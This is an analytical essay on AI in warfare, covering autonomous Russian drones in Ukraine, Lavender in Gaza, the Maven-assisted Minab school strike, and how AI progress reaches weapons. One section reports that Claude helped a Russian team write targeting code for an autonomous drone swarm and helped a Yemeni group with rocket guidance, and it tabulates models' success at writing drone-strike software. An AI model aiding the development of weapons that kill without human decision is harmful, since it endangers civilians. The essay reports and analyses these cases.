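Russia reportedly began using an attack drone called the V2U in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and machine vision, in recovered V2Us. The drone can navigate where jamming blocks satellite signals by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. McAuliffe writes that the V2U can select and attack targets after launch without an operator. Drones recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external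 communications equipment that an operator would need.

The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody could stop the drone after launch. It is weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. A camera and a computer make it more likely that software chose the target, but the drone might use them only to navigate. Investigators can be more confident if they read the software or see the drone do something that a stored route can't explain.

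Ukrainian investigators say they read the software of a drone that killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, small Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station there, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the drone's Nvidia computer was unencrypted and its object-recognition code was still readable. The investigators say the code showed what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

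People had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, and the software then looked for propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The drone never reached the tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that it failed to get around a building and exploded near people who were sheltering, and asks who intended those deaths. The operators did not select the three victims, and apparently the software did not either.

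This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the Bakhmut test, but nearly all of it comes from Ukraine. Officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. The fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article, so outsiders have to rely on Ukraine's account of its code. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, rightly writes only that experts "believe" the victims were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

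Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what we count as its target. If the target was the petrol station, the operators selected it and the software decided only where to hit it. If the target was any propane tank the drone could find, the software selected it. McAuliffe calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's. The classification makes no difference to the veto, because nobody could call the drone off.

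A pilot with a working link might have seen the people and turned away, or he might have aimed at them. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone pilots had deliberately attacked civilians around the city of Kherson, whom they could see on video. In Zaporizhzhia, too, people made a dangerous decision when they sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, before the software had decided anything.

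### Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, the dispute is over how carefully people checked targets that software had helped to find. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

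The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. The main check was confirming that the target was a man. Other software signalled when a target had entered his home, where the air force often bombed him along with his family. The officers also said the army at times accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

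If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 mistakes. Checking the target's sex would catch a mistake only if the software had marked a woman. It would miss a policeman whose phone calls resembled a militant's, or a man who shared a militant's name, and the officers described both kinds of mistake. Giving the officer 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds would have made little difference if he still checked only whether the target was a man.

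This was formally consent control, but when officers had to approve the list unless they noticed that a name belonged to a woman, they had little more than a veto over one type of error.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders weighed the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

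This disagreement may be partly about words, because a database that combines sources could also rank people. The Guardian later reported that an Israeli intelligence officer had described, in a 2023 talk, using machine learning to find previously unknown militants during fighting in 2021. His account makes the broad denial harder to accept, although he also stressed that people made the decisions.

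The claims about approval times are harder to settle. Accounts from six insiders are better evidence than an account from one, but the military has not released records that would let outsiders check how long officers spent on each target. The 20-second figure describes some officers' work at one stage of the war, and the 90% figure depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. The 37,000 figure counts people marked, not people attacked.

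### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a joint air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American staff used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs to help people organise information and prepare targets, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, calling it "instrumental" to the US war effort. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but officials familiar with a Pentagon inquiry also say Maven had a large role.

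In earlier wars, staff could spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking that each one fit the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped cut much of this work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

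That is one target every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to judge each one, because many work in parallel and planners can prepare targets before a war begins. Better measures would be how long a person spent checking each target and how many proposals people refused, but the Pentagon has published neither.

Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left staff less time to finalise targets. The demand for speed therefore came from people, and Maven helped staff meet it. Without such software, they might have had to attack fewer targets on the first day or start the war later. We cannot tell how many fewer, because planners could also have used more staff or skipped checks.

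The Pentagon says its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", NDTV reports, but its revised targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions. The accounts of the war with Iran are consistent with the Pentagon's statement, since they describe Maven preparing information for people who approved the strikes.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, although counts of the children vary slightly.

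The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the main US targeting database still listed the school as a military site. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by about 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Officials reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the database entry.

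The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest safer ways to attack. No one from those teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Maven played a narrower part in this than some headlines imply. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence, but it did not. This resembles the errors of omission that automation bias can cause.

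There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The software may have worked as intended even if the staff relied on it too much, because they could have expected it to perform checks it was never built to do.

The Pentagon inquiry lists over-reliance on AI as one cause of the school strike, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to an October Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. But the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report by then, so this account of its findings comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters. A separate UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike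 was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

The school might have been hit even if the staff had worked without Maven, because they would still have had the wrong database entry. A slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent image, but several peacetime reviews, done with less hurry, had already missed the error. The lack of a civilian-harm review may have mattered more, because those teams exist to look for this kind of evidence.

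Software might also have caught the mistake. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. NDTV reports that several targeting experts want a simpler automated check that would compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person.

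### Where people lost the veto

| Case | Who chose the target | Who or what set the final aim point | Could a person still stop the strike? | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | A person | Software, following the person's choice | Only while the link worked | Widely reported, but no reliable count |
| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Software, within an area people chose | Software | No, once the drones were searching | One drone maker's account, with no video |
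| Russia's V2U | Reportedly software | Reportedly software | Not in examples without communications | Ukrainian analysis of wreckage |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People chose the petrol station | Software, which reportedly sought propane tanks and missed | No | Ukrainian forensic findings, partly checked by reporters |
| Lavender in Gaza | Software marked people and officers approved them | People planning the strike | Yes | Six anonymous officers, whom the military contradicts |
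| Minab, February 2026 | People, using an outdated entry and Maven | People | Yes, at least until launch | Anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry |

In the Bakhmut test and at Zaporizhzhia, humans lost their veto because no one could reach the drones, so more supervisors would not have helped. In Gaza and Iran, people still had the authority to say no, but according to the insiders, the number of targets and the pace of the campaign left little time to use it.

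That shortage of time was partly a choice. If an analyst needs half an hour to check a target properly, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could check all 37,000 people on Lavender's list in under three weeks, and 1,000 targets in Iran in five hours. Both armies may have had too few analysts with the right skills, and a militant may move while someone checks his file. But delaying the strike on the school by a day to look at a new satellite image would have had little downside, because the building was not going to move.

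The two kinds of failure also leave different evidence. Investigators of the Minab strike could find the system where the 2019 warning had stopped, and work out who had and had not reviewed the site. After the Bakhmut test, the crews could inspect the bodies and the truck but had no recording of what the drones had recognised before they attacked.

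## How does progress in AI reach weapons?

Progress in AI reaches weapons by at least four routes. Engineers put image recognition on small computers inside the weapon and use AI to write weapon software. Intelligence staff use AI to find more targets, and developers use software to coordinate groups of machines. Progress in AI-written software and intelligence analysis quite closely tracks progress in *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models. Onboard recognition and group coordination rely mostly on smaller models and older methods, though frontier models can now help write the code for both.

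### Recognition on a small computer

A drone that steers itself to a target has to process its own video, because jamming may cut it off from any larger computer. Its processor must be light, use little power and be cheap enough to lose. Frontier models run on racks of processors in data centres, so engineers give the drone a small model trained to pick out a few kinds of object.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) relays the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of how the system works. Software finds the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, as on Russia's V2U. Near the target, the software takes over the steering and searches the live video for military equipment.

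Recognition is difficult because a distant target covers few pixels. As a rough example, if the drone's camera has a 50-degree field of view and produces a picture 640 pixels wide, the picture spans about 370 metres of ground at a distance of 400 metres, and a car 4.5 metres long covers about eight pixels. At 100 metres, the car covers about 31. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels the 300 metres between those points in about 11 seconds. If the car is dull green and parked against a hedge, eight pixels may not stand out. A sharper camera would help, but it would also give the small processor more data to handle.

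Ukrainian units avoid part of the problem by having a person mark the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI improves individual functions, such as tracking a target or flying the last stretch toward it, but typically does not find, select and engage targets by itself. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that people still had to retrain the software for new or complex surroundings.

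Even so, terminal guidance has spread quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine began using it on a large scale in short-range FPV drones in 2025 and in fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. The fixed-wing drones cost thousands of dollars each and have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. RSIS also reports that analysts identified 130 strikes by drones of this range on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, or about four a day. Analysts can count only strikes they find evidence of, so the true number was probably higher.

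### Do guided drones hit more often?

*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (Freedberg, 2025) reports that terminal guidance raised the accuracy of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones used per hit from nearly seven to 1.3.

Breaking Defense (2025) describes guided drones as three or four times as likely to hit. That fits the percentages only if pilots hit about 20% of the time without AI, because a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. It also reports an estimate by the analyst Kateryna Bondar that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%. The article expects "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" from this, but the change in the mix of drones would produce a much smaller gain. If Ukraine bought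 the same total and half its drones became three or four times as likely to hit, the number of hits would rise by a factor of between 2 and 2.5:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

These hit rates come from wartime reporting rather than a controlled trial. Units may have given the guided drones to their best crews, or not counted drones that crashed on the way. The rates also measure how well software follows a person's choice of target, so they are weak evidence of how well it would choose targets itself. If a pilot marked a vegetable truck by mistake and the drone flew into it, the strike would still count as a hit.

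Better guidance therefore makes a mistaken approval more dangerous. If the hit rate rises from 15% to 75%, a wrongly approved strike is five times as likely to hit its target.

### AI that writes weapon software

A model far too large to run on a drone can still improve the drone by writing its code. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, that began work in mid-May 2026 on software for a swarm of FPV attack drones. Claude helped write and test code that coordinated the drones and steered them to their targets. The team designed the system so that a small onboard language model could select targets, including people, and order the detonation without a human decision.

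The developers tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* (Tom's Hardware) notes that it is unclear whether any of the drones flew. Anthropic concluded that the team was not a Russian state body and could not verify the team's claims of state funding. The company banned the accounts, but Claude had already saved code directly into the team's own files. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. The case shows that some developers use frontier models for such work, but it is unclear how many do.

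Anthropic also describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude took the place of software engineers, but the group still had to get a guided rocket to work. Its test firing apparently failed, and the group went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

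Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models from a year earlier would have been worse at improving drone or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The company's tests show large differences between current models. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), five models each wrote software to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. The software received the vehicle's position in the first video frame and then had to track it. Each model had 12 launches to test and revise its code, and repeated the exercise five times in each setting. The table gives the share of launches that hit.

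| Vehicle | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, in bright colours | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Low contrast with the background | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

No model consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. The simulated camera had the same resolution and field of view as the one in the earlier calculation, so a distant vehicle was only a few pixels long.

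The models had similar trouble with satellite navigation in a separate test. Most wrote software that could fly a route using a genuine GPS signal. When the signal dropped out near the end, Opus 5's drone typically finished 15 to 20 metres from its destination, and Kimi K3's finished more than 100 metres away. Every model did badly when a false signal gradually drew the drone off course.

Anthropic treats these results as a lower bound because the models had no internet access and no help from a human engineer. They also did not use trained recognition models, which a real developer could add. But the simulated scenery was much simpler than a real battlefield, and hardware could not break. Anthropic also has an interest in the findings, since it cites them to argue for keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states.

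Kimi K3 matters more than you would expect from its scores because it is a Chinese *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A team banned from Claude could switch to such a model. The help would be weaker, but no company could cut the team off.

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wants to use AI to develop software faster. Its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction calls AI-assisted development "a significant force multiplier" but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for safety or security, and developers remain accountable for the result. MeriTalk adds that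 automated tests written by AI also need review. This is sensible because a model that misunderstands a task could write faulty code and then a test that the code passes.

These rules move work from writing to checking. Code.mil, a US defence software site, likewise warns that generative AI introduces new kinds of error and turns developers from creators into reviewers. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that teams at one US naval weapons laboratory reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it goes into use. If the pieces of code are of similar size, the teams examine more than three for each one they keep. They clearly use their power to refuse code, but the figure does not show how many faults they miss.

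Cheap drones may benefit first from progress in AI. An article in War on the Rocks argues that small, uncrewed machines will gain most from faster programming, because they face lighter safety checks than crewed aircraft or ships. These drones are also the weapons that armed forces buy in the largest numbers.

### AI that finds more targets

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a set of AI *agents*, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to help manage battles and choose targets. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says, as it does of its other AI, that the software does not choose or attack targets by itself. Defense One (2026) reported continuing concerns about how to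 govern such agents.

The announcement describes a goal rather than a measured result. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) planned to set up a framework first and deploy the initial targeting agents within the programme's first year. The CDAO described the project's intended scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the damage.

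In Anthropic's September tests, models had to work out which accounts in a set of invented social media posts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

At those speeds, an analyst could read three cases in an eight-hour shift and the model could assess 43. If every assessment led to a nomination and each nomination took her half an hour to check, she could check only 16 of the 43. The test is better evidence of speed than of accuracy, because the posts were artificial and, as Anthropic acknowledges, the test resembles surveillance in a city more than locating a target on a battlefield.

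Ukraine may already have gone further in narrower tasks. CSIS estimates that AI there replaces 99% of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. If so, the same staff could process about 100 times as much material, although much of it would contain no targets.

In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to analyse intelligence "at a scale and speed far exceeding human capacity" and to speed up operations, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also suggests using AI to compare information about a target from several sources, which could catch some targets nominated by mistake.

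Both uses depend on accurate records. Andrew Mapes, a Pentagon AI official, warned in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the department's AI capabilities would succeed unless it put its data in order. A better model that relied on the outdated entry for the school in Minab might still have nominated the school as a target, and done so sooner.

Advances in frontier AI can reach intelligence analysis quickly because the model runs in a data centre and works largely with text and images, as it does for civilian customers. A supplier can upgrade it by installing a new version on a secure network, without changing any weapon. NDTV reports that Anthropic already provides AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. The CDAO reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, has reached a million users and nearly 40 million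 prompts, or about 40 per user. These figures show wide access, but they don't measure how much of the use concerns targeting.

### Software that coordinates groups

Coordinating a group of drones mostly means assigning tasks, planning routes and preventing collisions, all of which conventional algorithms can do. In the Fort Campbell exercise in November 2021, one person commanded about a hundred robots. That was a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so progress in language models cannot explain the result.

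Newer models could still help with coordination, for example by turning a commander's spoken order into tasks for each drone or by revising a plan after losses. The Russian team's design, with a small language model on board, is an early attempt to combine the two kinds of software, but nobody has shown that it works in flight.

The CDAO says that Swarm Forge, a project with US Special Operations Command, took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. This suggests that a force can field such software quickly if it wants to. But the claim does not cover how many drones each operator commanded or whether the drones worked under jamming.

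### What general AI progress does not measure

The best-known measure of general progress is the *time horizon* published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold a year. The estimate depends on the choice of tasks. METR's previous set gave a doubling time of 165 days, and the new one raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that the current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by May 2026.

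Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the trend is relevant to AI that writes code for weapons, but much less so to onboard recognition. A model working on a software task can run its code, find a mistake and try again, using as much computing power as its owner will pay for. A drone's processor has a few seconds and one attempt, while an enemy tries to mislead it with camouflage, decoys and false signals. A sevenfold increase in time horizons would also add no detail to the drone's camera image, in which a car 400 metres away is eight pixels long.

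A 50% success rate is also too low for many military purposes. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* shows that a model can be less reliable than its best runs suggest. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs tested 15 general models on five tasks that make up the software a drone needs to find and follow a person in an office. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched a reference solution on four tasks in at least one of ten runs, but on only three tasks on average. Across the models, average performance lagged about six months behind the best runs. When flying a real drone, Fable 5 followed a person well but also flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

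### How long does each route take?

No published figure gives the delay between the release of a particular model and its use in a weapon. Anthropic's account of the Russian team, for example, does not identify the version of Claude it used. The dates that do exist allow only a rough comparison:

| Route | Starting point | Use by a force or weapon developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard recognition | Nvidia began selling its Orin computers in 2022 | Russia's V2U drone, which carried one, reportedly entered use in early 2025 | About three years |
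| AI-written software | The Russian team opened its Claude accounts in late 2025 and early 2026 | It began its drone software in mid-May 2026 | Months |
| Intelligence analysis | The Pentagon unveiled Agent Network in January 2026 | It planned to deploy the first targeting agents within the programme's first year | About a year, if on schedule |
| Group coordination | One person commanded about 100 robots in 2021 | Nobody had used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine by 2026, in Tollast's judgement | More than four years |

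The gaps are measured from different starting points, so they are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with the practical obstacles. A programmer can use a new model the day she gets access, while a force that wants better recognition has to install a new model on thousands of drones and retrain it for the local terrain.

AI-written software could narrow the longer gaps, since the Russian team used one frontier model to work on both recognition and coordination. Even if frontier models stopped improving, weapons would probably keep becoming more autonomous for several years, because armed forces have not yet equipped most of their drones with the software that already exists.

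## Is AI progress what pushes armed forces towards autonomy?

AI progress makes new kinds of autonomy possible, but it does not predict well when armed forces will adopt them. In Ukraine, jamming explains the timing better. American officials often cite rivals and cost as reasons for adopting autonomy. Their programmes have fallen behind mainly because of slow purchasing and missing parts.

A proposed cause of military autonomy is more convincing if armed forces adopted autonomy after it appeared, if they name it as a reason, and if forces adopt less autonomy where it is absent. None of these tests is conclusive here, because the causes tend to occur together and officials give the reasons that will win them funding.

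### Five causes compared

Better AI arrived well before the demand for it. In his RUSI article, Tollast dates two advances to 2015: YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a method that more than doubled the speed of object recognition, and an Nvidia chip small enough to run it on a drone. By late 2016, the US military had launched 100 small drones with these chips from a fighter jet. Developers had also shown interceptor drones that used machine vision to hunt other drones, nearly a decade before Ukraine used them in combat. The delay was partly technical, because the early chips were slower and too expensive for disposable drones.

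Warships had automatic defences such as Aegis decades before modern AI, because a missile over open sea is easy to recognise. Modern AI matters more for targets that are harder to recognise, such as a truck beside a hedge. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth does cite technology as a reason for change, as he believes it is advancing faster than the military can buy it.

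Jamming fits the timing in Ukraine much more closely. Terminal guidance spread there in 2025, after Russian jamming had made ordinary radio-controlled drones unreliable. Pilots of fibre-optic drones serve in the same short-handed army and could use the same recognition software, but the cable keeps their link open, and they generally steer by hand until impact. Similarly, US crews flew armed Predator and Reaper drones for most of two decades against opponents who could seldom jam them, and a person decided whether to fire each missile.

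But if the pilot can pick a target before jamming cuts the link, jamming is no reason to let software choose one. On a long flight behind enemy lines, the link may fail before then.

A shortage of people explains the push towards autonomy less well. The US Army's recruiting recovered in 2025, yet the following spring the Pentagon planned to spend nearly $55 billion on drones and autonomy, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Britain's forces have stopped shrinking, and its government still wants swarms. China has about two million people on active duty and shows off swarms on state television. Japan and South Korea name the shortage as a reason, but South Korea's border plan uses AI to watch the fence and leaves the response to soldiers. The shortage may matter more later. In Salon, McAuliffe expects that fully autonomous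 drones could let a force operate large numbers of them with fewer people.

American plans emphasise cost. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists a better "cost-exchange ratio" among the aims of Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones. A defender who has to fire a $1 million missile at each $50,000 drone spends 20 times as much as the attacker. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the mission of a planned US command also includes "winning the cost exchange".

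This is a reason to buy cheap drones, but not necessarily autonomous ones, since a person can pilot a cheap drone. Cost is a more direct reason for autonomy when software improves accuracy. At the hit rates reported from Ukraine, a drone with terminal guidance saves money if it costs less than five times as much as an unguided one. Armed forces also adopt autonomy for reasons other than cost, as with automatic missile defences on warships.

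Officials cite fear of a rival more openly than any other reason. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said Replicator would help the United States overcome China's "advantage in mass". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as reasons for higher military spending.

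But a rival can justify almost any weapon, not just autonomous ones. The same committee's bill would provide $47.2 billion for munitions and only $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The US Navy saw China as a rival for the past decade but still put most of its money into traditional ships, aircraft and submarines, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). It is hard to say what forces would do without a rival, because almost every force that buys autonomous weapons has an enemy in mind.

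Jamming therefore best explains why armed forces adopt terminal guidance, while rivalry and cost better explain why the United States wants so many machines. All these plans need good software, but so far better software has rarely led armed forces to adopt autonomy unless they had a military problem for it to solve.

### When both sides delegate

Rivalry could still push two countries further than either wants to go. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to keep a human veto over every strike or delegate strikes to machines. In this table of illustrative numbers, A's result comes first and B's second, and higher is better.

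| | B keeps the veto | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the veto | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its veto, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping its own. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 0 by keeping its veto. A does better by delegating in either case, and so does B. Both therefore delegate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept their vetoes. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

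The table assumes that delegation costs its owner nothing. In practice, an unreliable weapon might attack its owner's troops, kill civilians whose deaths cost the owner allies, or start a war during a crisis. We can call the expected harm *h* and subtract it from a country's result whenever that country delegates. If *h* is 1.5, the results are:

| | B keeps the veto | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
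| A keeps the veto | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A delegates | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If B keeps the veto, A now does best to keep its own, because it gets 3 rather than the 2.5 it would get by delegating. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual delegation, since a country that holds back alone gets nothing. A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

With these numbers, restraint is stable whenever *h* is more than 1, because delegating against a restrained rival then yields less than 3:

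4 − *h* < 3

If *h* is more than 2, a country should keep its veto even when its rival delegates, because delegating would leave it with less than 0:

2 − *h* < 0

AI progress could therefore speed up delegation by making weapons more reliable, even if every government cites its rival as the reason. If *h* fell from 3 to 1.5, each side would now hold back only if it trusted the other to do the same. If *h* fell below 1, each side would delegate regardless of what it expected the other to do.

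Countries in a long contest can sometimes sustain restraint even in the first game. Compared with mutual restraint, a country that delegates gains one point in each round until its rival notices and retaliates, then loses one point in each round. The later losses deter cheating only if the rival notices quickly. A software update might turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, and the rival might learn of it only by examining the wreckage.

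The evidence from Ukraine on choosing targets fits the second table better than the first. Neither side appears to let software choose targets routinely, though both have reportedly tried it. Anthony King's view that human control is still more effective suggests that *h* is high. Both sides use terminal guidance widely. For that task *h* is lower, because a person has already picked the target and many failures are simply misses.

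But this restraint looks fragile. Ukrainian officials may relax their rule that a person must be involved in the final stage of an attack. According to McAuliffe, Russian officials emphasise the ability to limit a weapon or switch it off, but do not insist that a person verify each target. Ukraine therefore has little reason to count on Russian restraint. Both armies may also be holding back only because they lack enough working systems, in which case we can infer little from their behaviour about what they would do with better ones.

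### Commands, budgets and faster approvals

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would bring together the US military's scattered drone programmes. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November set these deadlines:

- *4 December 2026:* send guidance to the forces and direct them on careers in robotics.
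- *31 December 2026:* consult Congress about the command's powers, including over purchasing.
- *7 January 2027:* nominate a commander.
- *1 October 2027:* begin initial operations.

The command "remains a concept", according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The article says the president can create it under existing law, but the commander needs Senate confirmation and the purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require new legislation. Vincent, however, writes that even creating the command requires Congress to act. According to the memo, if Congress passes nothing, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has. A draft Senate bill would set up a similar command with weaker purchasing powers.

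The planned increase in spending is large, but much of the money may never arrive. Trimble's *Debrief* reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from Replicator, began in late 2025 with about $225 million. The Pentagon then requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, more than 240 times as much. It sought most of this through *reconciliation*, which lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a $350 billion reconciliation package includes $53.6 billion for drones.

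In October Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion to build autonomous and robotic systems on a larger scale. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) describes this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but since both were to come through reconciliation, they are probably largely the same money. The article breaks down the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
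|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defending against uncrewed systems | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under threat of attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Only 8% is explicitly for autonomy. Other purchases may include autonomous functions, but the budget does not show how many of the machines could attack without a person's approval.

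In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems through the regular budget. Soon afterwards, the reconciliation route appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Coons*. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* that if Congress refuses the money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones. Making that sacrifice would be stronger evidence of commitment than a large request.

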